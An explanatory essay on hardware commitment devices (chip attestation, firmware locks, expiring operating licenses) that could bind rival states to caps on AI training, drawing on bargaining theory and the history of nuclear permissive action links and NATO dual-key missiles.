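# Technical commitment devices that could bind states to AI restraint

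## Why rival states cannot simply promise, and what a binding device would add

A commitment device makes breaking a promise impossible, slow or damaging to the promiser, even if the promiser later wants to break it. One example is a savings account that stays locked until retirement. AI policy researchers have proposed such devices for states, and most of the proposals rely on the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The devices would hold rival states, especially the United States and China, to a promise to limit how large or capable the AI systems on their territory may become.

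A government might want an agreed limit on AI because it fears systems that escape human control, or because it fears that a rival will gain an overwhelming military advantage first. Either way, it has little reason to hold back unless the other side does too, and keeps doing so in later years, when breaking the agreement may look far more attractive than it did at the signing. Courts and police can enforce agreements within a country, but no comparable authority can enforce them between great powers.

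### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that war destroys wealth they could have divided. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but both know that one of them will later have a reason to break it. He compared this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings keep many business partners honest, but they do not help here, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

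Fearon's main case is a shift in power. State A is growing stronger. In every period it demands some share of whatever the two states dispute, and state B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning that war is p₁ now and p₂, a higher number, from the next period on. War costs B an amount c, and both states value each later period at a fraction δ of the one before. Once A is strong it will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most that B will concede rather than fight. B can foresee this, and attacks at once if

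δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 in the first period to 0.7 afterward, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If holding the whole prize for one period is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 10. Suppose also that war costs B 2. If B attacks now, it expects 4. If it waits, it expects at most 1.9, because even if A concedes the whole prize in the first period, A will take nine tenths of it in every later one. An even split forever would be worth 5 to each side, more than either expects from war now. The split fails only because A cannot reliably promise to keep accepting half once it is stronger.

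Fearon assumed in this model that both governments know each other's strength and motives perfectly, so the bargain fails without any deception, and better intelligence would not save it. He illustrated this with 1914, when Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might gladly have promised moderation to avoid an attack, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In Fearon's reading, this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he did not claim that it caused the war by itself.

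Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and stated it generally. Let V be the value of everything the two states will ever divide, and let M₁ and M₂ be what each could secure for itself by force. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth of state 1's power in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the condition holds when one side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points.

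Speed matters as much as size in this condition. If the same total gain comes in steps, each smaller than the savings from peace, a bargain remains available at every step. In Powell's discussion of territory, concessions that shift the military odds smoothly need not lead to war, but the loss of a mountain pass that shifts them all at once can. An AI commitment device can therefore be useful even if it does not hold forever. It can also turn a sudden breakout (a party's open or secret abandonment of the limits to gain a lead) into a slow one, which lengthens the response window, the time in which the other parties can still act before the lead becomes decisive.

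Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since that removes the rival's reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described the general idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." In one of his examples, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can only take the $16,000 offer or leave it.

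Schelling also saw that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet, so a commitment is only as firm as the resolve of whoever can release the promiser from it. Promises to a rival are harder still when governments cannot sue each other. Schelling noted that a company can borrow and sign contracts because it has the "right" to be sued. Governments without that right have to change the situation itself. He suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

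### Raising the price of a breach, or removing the option

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this literature to AI. It examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a large AI lead to threaten their survival. That is a promise about using powerful AI, whereas a limit on development is a promise not to build it, but both raise the same problem and the same distinctions apply.

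Patell and Guest separate costly signals from what they call foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal leaves the forbidden option open and attaches costs to it or to the promise. The best-known version is tying hands, where the promiser incurs a cost only if it breaks its word, as when a president would lose face by dropping a public pledge. A state can also spend money now or take on future upkeep, regardless of what happens later, but an aggressive state would accept those costs as readily as a peaceful one, since both want rivals to stay calm while the lead grows. Costs that a state recovers through good behavior, such as assets left with a third party, work better in principle. But as with tied hands, in the simplest version of Patell and Guest's model the penalty restrains an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance.

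They give two reasons why ordinary promises about powerful AI are weaker than promises about, say, tariffs. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state whose economy AI has multiplied, and the countries that would impose it may have lost their leverage. The second is the type shift problem, in which the character of the state making the promise changes. Standard signaling models give each state a fixed "type," peaceful or aggressive, but governments lose elections, and leaders who meant their promise may change once overwhelming power is within reach.

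A foreclosure guarantee removes the option to defect. If it works, neither the size of the temptation nor a change of government matters. Patell and Guest call this route more speculative, with good reason. Rivals would have to believe that every known system carries the restriction and that no unknown systems exist. A restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor, and AI's inventions can be dangerous even if the AI itself is harmless.

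These objections apply almost as strongly to locks on chips, since locking the chips in ten data centers does not restrict an eleventh. One advantage of limits on development over pledges about use is that they apply before the lead exists, while the state making the promise still needs other states' markets and fears their armies.

How tightly rivals would need to be bound depends on how large an advantage they expect AI to give. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state a "decisive strategic advantage," the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely, because the state would have to reduce nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. Rivals who are unsure that AI will give such an advantage need less reassurance than those who are certain of it, and may need it only until the balance of power changes again.

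### What a limit can take hold of

Schelling observed that when nobody can see whether a party keeps its promise, the parties may have to bargain over something visible instead. Governments cannot easily observe how dangerous an AI model is, but they have a better chance of observing the compute (computing capacity or its use) that went into it. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 of these chips for nearly four months at full speed, and longer in practice.

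In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the standard account of why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large runs need thousands of chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical goods, and the operations chips perform can be counted. A handful of firms also dominate the crucial steps of production, including chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This account dates from early 2024, and each of these advantages can erode. Sastry and colleagues warned that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, that some dangerous specialized models need little of it, and that controls give states a reason to build their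 own supply chains.

Firmware is the low-level software that decides whether and how a chip operates, so whoever can change the firmware can change the chip's rules. Manufacturers protect it with digital signatures. A signature is a number computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key holder produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A chip that stores the public key can therefore reject any instruction that lacks a valid signature. Designers can also divide the authority among n key holders so that any k of them can authorize an action but fewer cannot, which is called k-of-n approval.

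In attestation, the chip itself holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about its identity, its firmware or the work it has done. A foreign government can check that statement without visiting the building. The check is reliable only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge statements. No mathematical proof can show that the manufacturer kept no copy.

### Checking a cap, punishing a breach, blocking a run

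Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run on their territory will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. They could attach three different things to this cap.

States that agree to cap the size of AI training runs could check each other's compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips sealed in tamper-resistant enclosures with a second processor that monitors the work. Such chips could attest that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations without revealing the actual figure, which a company might regard as a trade secret. This would verify compliance but not prevent a breach. If China exceeded the cap, the United States would find out, perhaps within days, but the run would continue. Early detection can still be enough to keep both sides within the cap when a breach brings little advantage before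 the other side catches up, and researchers have modeled when that holds.

Other states could also punish a breach by cutting off chip sales, imposing sanctions or resuming their own large runs. But punishment needs a new decision by governments that may prefer to avoid a confrontation. Schelling argued that once the forbidden act has happened, the threat has failed and carrying it out only hurts both sides. A state that breaks its promise might therefore expect to escape punishment. Schelling concluded that a credible threat should leave little room for judgment. Automatic enforcement follows that advice by triggering the penalty without a new human decision, but a false alarm could also trigger it.

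The two governments could also make a breach physically hard. The chips' firmware could count the operations in a run and halt it at the cap unless it received a message signed by both governments. To exceed the cap, China would then have to defeat the lock on tens of thousands of chips or assemble as many chips without one. Petrie and colleagues argue that under rules of this sort even the most powerful states could not easily withdraw alone. They add that a state able to make chips could still withdraw gradually by producing unlocked ones, so the lock would delay its exit by a length of time that depends on its factories.

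Blocking still requires checking. A lock reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that every relevant chip has one and that no one has swapped the firmware. A lock also has a drawback that verification lacks, because it holds even when there are good reasons to lift the cap. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today that the United States would surrender sovereignty in such a fundamental way, and far from obvious that it should.

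Proposals for AI differ in where they place the constraint. Some would require chips to have an operating license that expires unless renewed. Others would require several states to sign off on a large training run before it can start, or have chips enforce rules that the states write together. Rivals might instead hold the power to shut down each other's data centers, or move the largest runs to a computing center that no state controls alone.

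Whether any of these devices would bind a state depends first on who holds the keys, since no government must be able to use or cancel the lock alone. It depends too on what the lock doesn't cover, such as chips already sold or factories outside the agreement, and on what happens when a party leaves. The chips might stop at once, run down over months or keep working. It also matters whether anyone has built and operated something similar. Patell and Guest cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that such restrictions are feasible, but they note that those locks restrain the people who handle a weapon and leave the military that owns it free to fire.

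## Nuclear weapon locks and NATO's dual-key arrangements

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside an American nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting PALs to weapons it had stationed in Europe, many of which allied pilots and missile crews would deliver in a war. In Britain, Italy and Turkey, it also shared control of whole missiles with the host government, so that neither could fire without the other. PALs and these shared controls are probably the closest systems to the proposed locks on AI chips that any state has built and operated.

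### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon goes off only if enough electrical energy reaches its detonators, and a permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuits that supply it. In a design that Los Alamos scientists sketched in January 1961, a cable connected a socket near the weapon's surface to a decoder deep inside. The decoder closed the arming circuit only when it received the right code through the cable. To bypass the decoder, a thief would have had to take the bomb apart and put it back together.

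In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) distinguished PALs from "use control systems," which regulate the missile or aircraft. A thief who unbolts a warhead from its missile leaves the use control system behind, but the PAL stays with the warhead, inside a tamper-resistant barrier.

The earliest locks were mechanical and had three digits. A thief trying one combination every ten seconds could have tried all 1,000 in under three hours. Later types take six or twelve digits and count wrong entries. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that entering too many false codes on the newer types, or trying to bypass the lock, would disable the weapon until the factory rebuilt it. Some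 types also accept several codes, so one transmission can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Some codes permanently disable the weapon.

An unlock code is different from an order to fire. The codes that an American president carries only prove that an order comes from the president. Military commands above the units that handle the weapons hold the unlock codes, known as permissive action link (PAL) codes.

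### Kennedy's order

US law required American custody of American warheads, but around 1960 that custody could be weak. Visiting inspectors in Germany and Turkey saw fighters on the runway with live nuclear bombs under the wings and allied pilots in the cockpits, guarded by one young American sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if the plane suddenly took off, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to a briefing book that OpEdNews reprinted, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the further spread of nuclear weapons among the allies, and the weapons laboratories rushed to develop a lock.

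Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He attached a memorandum of May 29 by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single deranged person
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle
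- make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing safeguards gave some protection against a deranged individual. Engineers could not protect weapons against seizure until they could build one that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock.

He offered five programs. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million by June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every weapon sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, at $23.4 million, with completion due in August 1964. Including American units made the policy easier for allies to accept and addressed Wiesner's worry about troops acting alone in battle. In March 1963 the administration gave the work top priority in the US National Security Council's *Assignment of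 Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. Scholars of nuclear command call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. A lock can jam, or its code can fail to arrive because an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they ranked readiness higher. The developers changed the lock's name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping it would sound less restrictive to the military.

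Under Wiesner's memorandum, the services could restore their old state of readiness in an emergency. Any level of command could hold the codes, and headquarters could give them to the American custodian in the field. According to Bellovin, the Pentagon came to value the locks because they allowed it to place weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them in the first days of a war. The Navy mostly did not use PALs at sea, because few outsiders could seize a submarine's warheads and getting a code to a submerged boat is difficult.

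The best-known story of resistance to the locks concerns Minuteman, the long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s according to the National Park Service, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had installed a code but set it to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

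Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 shows a launch panel with eight code wheels, all at zero, and gives 00000000 as their normal setting. The launch checklist has no step for entering a code, only for turning a switch. Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, objects that the panel had only six wheels. He may have the later panel in mind, since a 1978 manual that Blair quotes gives the normal setting as "P7" repeated six times.

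The number of wheels matters less than whether crews already had the code. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, removed the enabling code from the launch center so that one of the two crew members could safely sleep on duty, according to a passage Blair quotes from the command's official 1977 history. From then on, crews would receive the code only with an authorized launch order. Before that change, a crew had everything it needed to fire, whatever the digits were.

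Bellovin points out that the Minuteman device was a use control system, so the story is not evidence that PALs in Europe failed. It still matters for commitment because the owner of a lock can defeat it by posting the code where operators can see it, and nobody outside will notice.

### Two keys for one missile

Dual-key control is older than the permissive action link (PAL). A PAL requires a code that the weapon's owner controls, whereas in a dual-key system two governments each hold a physical key, and the weapon fires only if both governments turn their keys. This is k-of-n approval with k and n both equal to two.

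Britain had reason to want a physical control on the use of nuclear weapons. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would launch a nuclear attack without the other's consent, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the understanding. The West German and Italian governments, by contrast, raised no questions about when or how the United States might use the weapons on their soil, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

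| System | Missile or aircraft | Warhead | Host's veto | American veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, Britain | British missile and crew | American custody | Key that starts the launch | Key that arms the warhead |
| Jupiter, Italy and Turkey | Host's missile, under NATO command | American custody | Launch key | Warhead key |
| Shared bombs today | Host's fighter and pilot | American guard, PAL in the bomb | Refusing to fly | Withholding the bomb or its code |

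*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) is the fullest history of the 60 Thor missiles. The British and American governments signed the Thor agreement on February 22, 1958, and the missiles served from 1959 to 1963. The prime minister's order reached the British crew through Bomber Command, while a separate American chain carried the president's order to a US officer at the same launch site. The Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* quotes Prime Minister Harold Macmillan telling Parliament in April 1957 that this arrangement gave the Americans "negative control," meaning they could stop a launch but not order one.

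Planners first intended to store the warheads apart from the missiles. Preparing a missile would then have taken 24 hours if the warheads were kept at the main bases, or 57 hours if they were all kept at one American airfield. With the warheads already mounted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about a day's warning of a Soviet attack, and the Royal Air Force and a US senator pressed for higher readiness. In May 1960 the two governments decided to mount the warheads permanently. A memorandum to the US secretary of state contained the complaint that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys."

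The American key was weaker than it looked, and the British crews who operated the missiles had more room to cheat than the Americans who held only the key. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer then modified all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was a game everybody played, apparently with good intentions. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles alone in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

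### Under strain

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thor missiles to 15 minutes' readiness. Twigge and Scott found that he apparently did this without consulting the Americans, though US officers at the sites would have seen it. The keys controlled firing but did not stop either side from preparing the missiles.

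Washington worried more about Turkey, where the 15 Jupiter missiles did not yet have the new locks. As a last safeguard, the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission.

In 1974 Greece intervened in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and two NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil came close to war. According to the US Department of Defense's official history, Greece pulled its forces out of NATO's military structure, and Turkey closed American intelligence sites after Congress suspended military aid. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed described an armed quarrel that year between two unnamed allies. Only Greece and Turkey fit the description. He wrote that the defense secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons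 there had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted them. By Reed's account it took two more years to finish installing the locks, which puts completion in 1976, twelve years later than Kennedy's advisers had planned.

Nobody seized a weapon. The National Security Archive reports that in mid-1975, as Turkey was closing American bases, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told President Ford that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly." American guards and Turkey's continued interest in the alliance had done at least as much as the locks to prevent a seizure. No publicly known theft or seizure has ever tested a PAL.

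According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the US Air Force reportedly guards a small number of bombs at six bases in five European countries, for delivery by the host countries' own aircraft. Even a perfect PAL would not guarantee control of these bombs, because once commanders release the codes, the lock no longer restrains anyone who has them. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires, and that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

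### Offering locks to rivals

American officials also offered knowledge about PALs to other nuclear powers, since an unauthorized launch by anyone could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states that the United States shared such information with the Soviet Union, and treats this as a precedent for sharing AI safety techniques with China. According to Reed, however, Washington approached Moscow as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people." A former Soviet general later implied that his side did have technical controls at some point. The offer seems well documented, but there is much less evidence that Moscow adopted anything from it.

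A state that accepts foreign help with weapon locks would have reason to be suspicious. The lock sits among the most secret parts of a warhead, so the state may have to reveal how its warhead works to get help installing one. The designer would also know the lock's weak points. Some American PALs accept a code that permanently disables the weapon, so a state that copied a foreign design would have to rule out a second code known only to the designer. Computer chips designed abroad raise similar doubts. States could avoid these doubts by sharing only general principles and building their own locks, but such a lock reassures only the state that built it.

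### Where the analogy breaks

No state has ever held a key to a rival's nuclear arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to joint control with the American plan of 1946 for international ownership of atomic energy, which never took effect. The Thor missile arrangement shows that two governments can build a mutual veto into hardware and keep it in place for four years. But Britain and the United States were allies with a common enemy, and the deal gave Britain missiles it did not yet have. An AI lock between the United States and China would have to work even though each government suspects the other of wanting it to fail.

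A state that fits its weapons with permissive action links (PALs) wants the locks to work. Their designers had in mind a thief or a desperate officer with hours or days and perhaps one weapon to practice on. A state trying to escape a limit on AI would own the building, control the guards and employ the engineers. It could ruin hundreds of chips while looking for a bypass, then use the method on the 100,000 identical chips that a very large training run needs. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not detonate a stolen weapon without the code. If that is right, it is encouraging for chip designers, but it doesn't show that a lock would hold against an opponent who can practice for as long as it likes.

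Nuclear weapons were also easier to lock than AI chips would be because there were fewer of them and they were under tighter control. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the Cold War (National Security Archive, *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?*, 2015). All of them belonged to one government, which kept them under guard, but fitting the locks still took some fourteen years from Kennedy's order. Much of the difficulty was in adding locks to existing weapons. Wiesner had recommended building an electronic lock into every future weapon, so that the option would always be there. Chipmakers could do the same with new chips, but not with those they have already sold.

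A locked bomb has no civilian use, and its owner loses nothing if it stays locked for thirty years. An AI chip earns money only while it runs, so its operator loses money every day that a lock wrongly withholds permission. Operators would have a constant reason to ask for looser rules, much as the Royal Air Force asked for mounted warheads. The strongest military argument against PALs was that a missile crew under attack has only minutes to fire. This argument applies less to AI training, because a run that starts a day late harms nobody and its operator can usually wait for a signature. It applies more to chips already in use in a hospital or an air defense system, where a mistaken refusal could kill people.

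## Chip licenses that expire

An AI chip earns money only while it runs, so a lock on it must let it work now but allow someone to stop it later. An operating license does this by giving the chip signed permission to do a limited amount of work. Once the chip has used up that permission, it stops or slows down unless a new license has arrived.

Two American research organizations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, proposed such licenses in January 2024, mainly with export controls in mind. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a smuggled chip would soon become useless if its license needed regular renewal. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) turned the idea into a design simple enough that manufacturers might add it to chips they have already sold, through a firmware update. Petrie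 called it offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator.

### What the chip checks

In this design, a license is a small file containing the ID number of one chip, the license's own number, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from substituting another key. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

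A licensed chip goes through the same steps every time it starts:

1. It checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It accepts a license only if the regulator's signature is valid, the chip ID matches its own, the allowance is reasonable, and the license number is higher than that of any license it has already used.
3. It permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the same license on it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
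4. It works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it reports an error and does no computation until the owner supplies one.

An owner applies for a license by sending the regulator a list of chip IDs, by email if necessary. A physical drive can carry the license into a data center that has no internet connection, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The regulator can also make renewal depend on the chip reporting its location or activity. This gives verification some force, because a government that stops reporting will lose the use of its chips when their licenses expire, even if no one punishes it.

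A chip whose license expires switches off without being sent a command. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a shutdown command cannot reliably reach chips in unknown locations if their owner has shielded them and disconnected them from the internet. Isolating licensed chips only prevents their licenses from being renewed.

The main limitation is that this license turns the whole chip on or off, whether the chip is being used for a huge training run or a weather forecast. A regulator enforcing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would need other evidence that a run had exceeded it, and refusing renewal would also stop everything else on those chips. Petrie and colleagues proposed a softer rule for their sealed flexHEG devices, which would still permit a basic set of safe actions without a license.

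A lock on every chip works wherever the chip is. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported on an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. They expected that spreading a training run over many small sites would undermine limits on cluster size but would probably affect licensing less.

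### Could existing chips do it within a year?

Petrie claimed in 2024 that existing AI chips could support licensing within a year if they had three fairly common features. Firmware verification blocks any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling an older signed version that has no license check. Secure memory, which keeps its contents without power and which an owner cannot easily alter, stores the chip's ID and the record of used licenses. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three, judging by its product brief. Petrie guessed that a demonstration would take three months and a more robust version six.

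Petrie was less sure how much secure memory was free. It might be only tens or hundreds of bits, and each license would permanently use up some of it. If a license takes one bit and a chip serves for five years, 100 spare bits allow a new license every 18 days, while 30 bits allow one only every two months. As an alternative, he proposed that each chip send a request containing random data at startup and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip would then need no record of old licenses, but it would need an answer from the regulator every time it restarted.

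Later work has neither confirmed nor refuted his timetable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says only that licensing by firmware update "may be possible" on current chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls licensing a controllable pause button, says a firmware version could come relatively quickly but warns that highly resourced actors might tamper with it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives checks on which country a chip is in, not licensing, as its example of a chip mechanism ready for immediate use.

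The most systematic assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), grades 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. It grades licensing that the hardware itself enforces as "requires R&D," meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Licensing built on the security features of today's commercial chips gets a near-term grade, but only where it does not have to withstand a determined attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie's firmware design belongs roughly in this second group.

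By 2025 Petrie himself thought firmware licensing could be vulnerable to a sophisticated attacker, because defeating a single check might unlock the whole chip. His newer design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block does one simple but essential job, such as routing data, and stops when its own license runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add the protections that makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found necessary.

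Only new chips could contain these blocks. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build a hardened security module, a part of the chip that blocks operation unless both the license and the firmware are up to date. According to Ansari, the same researchers allowed another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms started now, strong locks would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. CNAS therefore suggested starting with firmware licenses, then moving to chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally to tamper-proof chips. New hardware might also be attached to chips already in use, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses. This would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip.

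### License length sets the size of a breakout

A state that wants to leave an agreement does not have to defeat the lock, because it can start by using whatever its chips have left. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, on 30-day licenses that come up for renewal on different days of the month. When the other side stops renewing, some chips have one day left and others 29. The average is 15, so the chips can still deliver

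100,000 × 10¹⁵ × (15 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

at peak speed. Real training runs reach only part of the peak. At 40 percent, the state would get about 5 × 10²⁵.

According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The leftover work would therefore cover more than 200 such runs at peak speed, or about 90 at 40 percent of peak. It would also exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the leftover work is only about an eighth of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so it would not be enough for a forbidden run from scratch, though it could take a run that had legally reached the cap 13 percent beyond it.

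The work left over grows in proportion to both the length of the license and the number of chips:

| License length | Left over, 100,000 chips (FLOP) | Left over, 1 million chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 days | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |

A state with a million chips on 30-day licenses would have enough computing time left on them for an entire training run above the cap. An agreement that fixes the license length but lets the number of chips grow therefore becomes weaker every year.

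Staggering the renewal dates also limits how much computing a state can do after it leaves. If every license expired on the same day, a state could leave just after renewal and run all its chips for 30 days, which is twice as much computing as in the example. With staggered dates, half the chips would have stopped working by day 15, and the state would have done three quarters of the computing it could do after leaving. The other parties would have to act well within two weeks to prevent most of that computing.

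Spare licenses can make the breakout much larger. Petrie wanted chips to hold several licenses at once so that a late renewal would not interrupt work. One unused 30-day license per chip would triple the leftover work, from 15 days to 45. He proposed that regulators demand attestation that a chip had used its earlier licenses before they issued more.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the other side takes two weeks to notice a breach and stop renewing licenses, the breakout grows by 14 days of full output. With one-day licenses, that delay would account for nearly all of the breakout, so shortening the licenses further would achieve little.

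The total also depends on what a chip does when its license expires. In the RAND proposal, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping. That might keep a few essential services running. But 100,000 chips at 1 percent still compute as much as 1,000 at full speed, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, three times the European threshold. O'Gara and colleagues treat full shutdown and reduced capacity as equally available to a designer, and both require a throttle that the owner cannot bypass.

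Operators would resist very short licenses. Petrie's 2025 design works with roughly daily renewal for most of its blocks, but he recommended that licenses last long enough, perhaps days, to restore a broken connection. He suggested satellite links or couriers as a backup. A chip that restarts begins with no allowance, so chips would have to request new licenses after a power cut, and a failure at the regulator could stop every chip it serves. Each renewal also sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data center, which may worry operators who keep their machines offline to prevent leaks. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how much work each license should allow and how to check licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips.

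### When the regulator is a rival

Petrie's 2024 design was for regulators, such as the US government, that want to control who uses exported chips. He left open who should sign the licenses but advised against the manufacturer because of its conflict of interest. If the licenses are meant to bind a state, a rival or a group of states must sign them, because a state that signed its own licenses would approve its own chips. Petrie suggested having several regulators sign each license to limit the harm from a stolen key, and the same method would let a group of states sign jointly.

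The firmware design also depends on the manufacturer's signing key. Since the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, whoever controls the manufacturer's key can issue a new version that accepts a different regulator's licenses or needs none at all. This does not weaken American export controls, because Nvidia is subject to American law. In a treaty between the United States and China, however, Washington could press Nvidia to remove the license check from American chips, and Beijing would know it. The Chinese government could press Huawei in the same way. Firmware licensing could therefore bind China's use of Nvidia chips but could hardly bind the United States.

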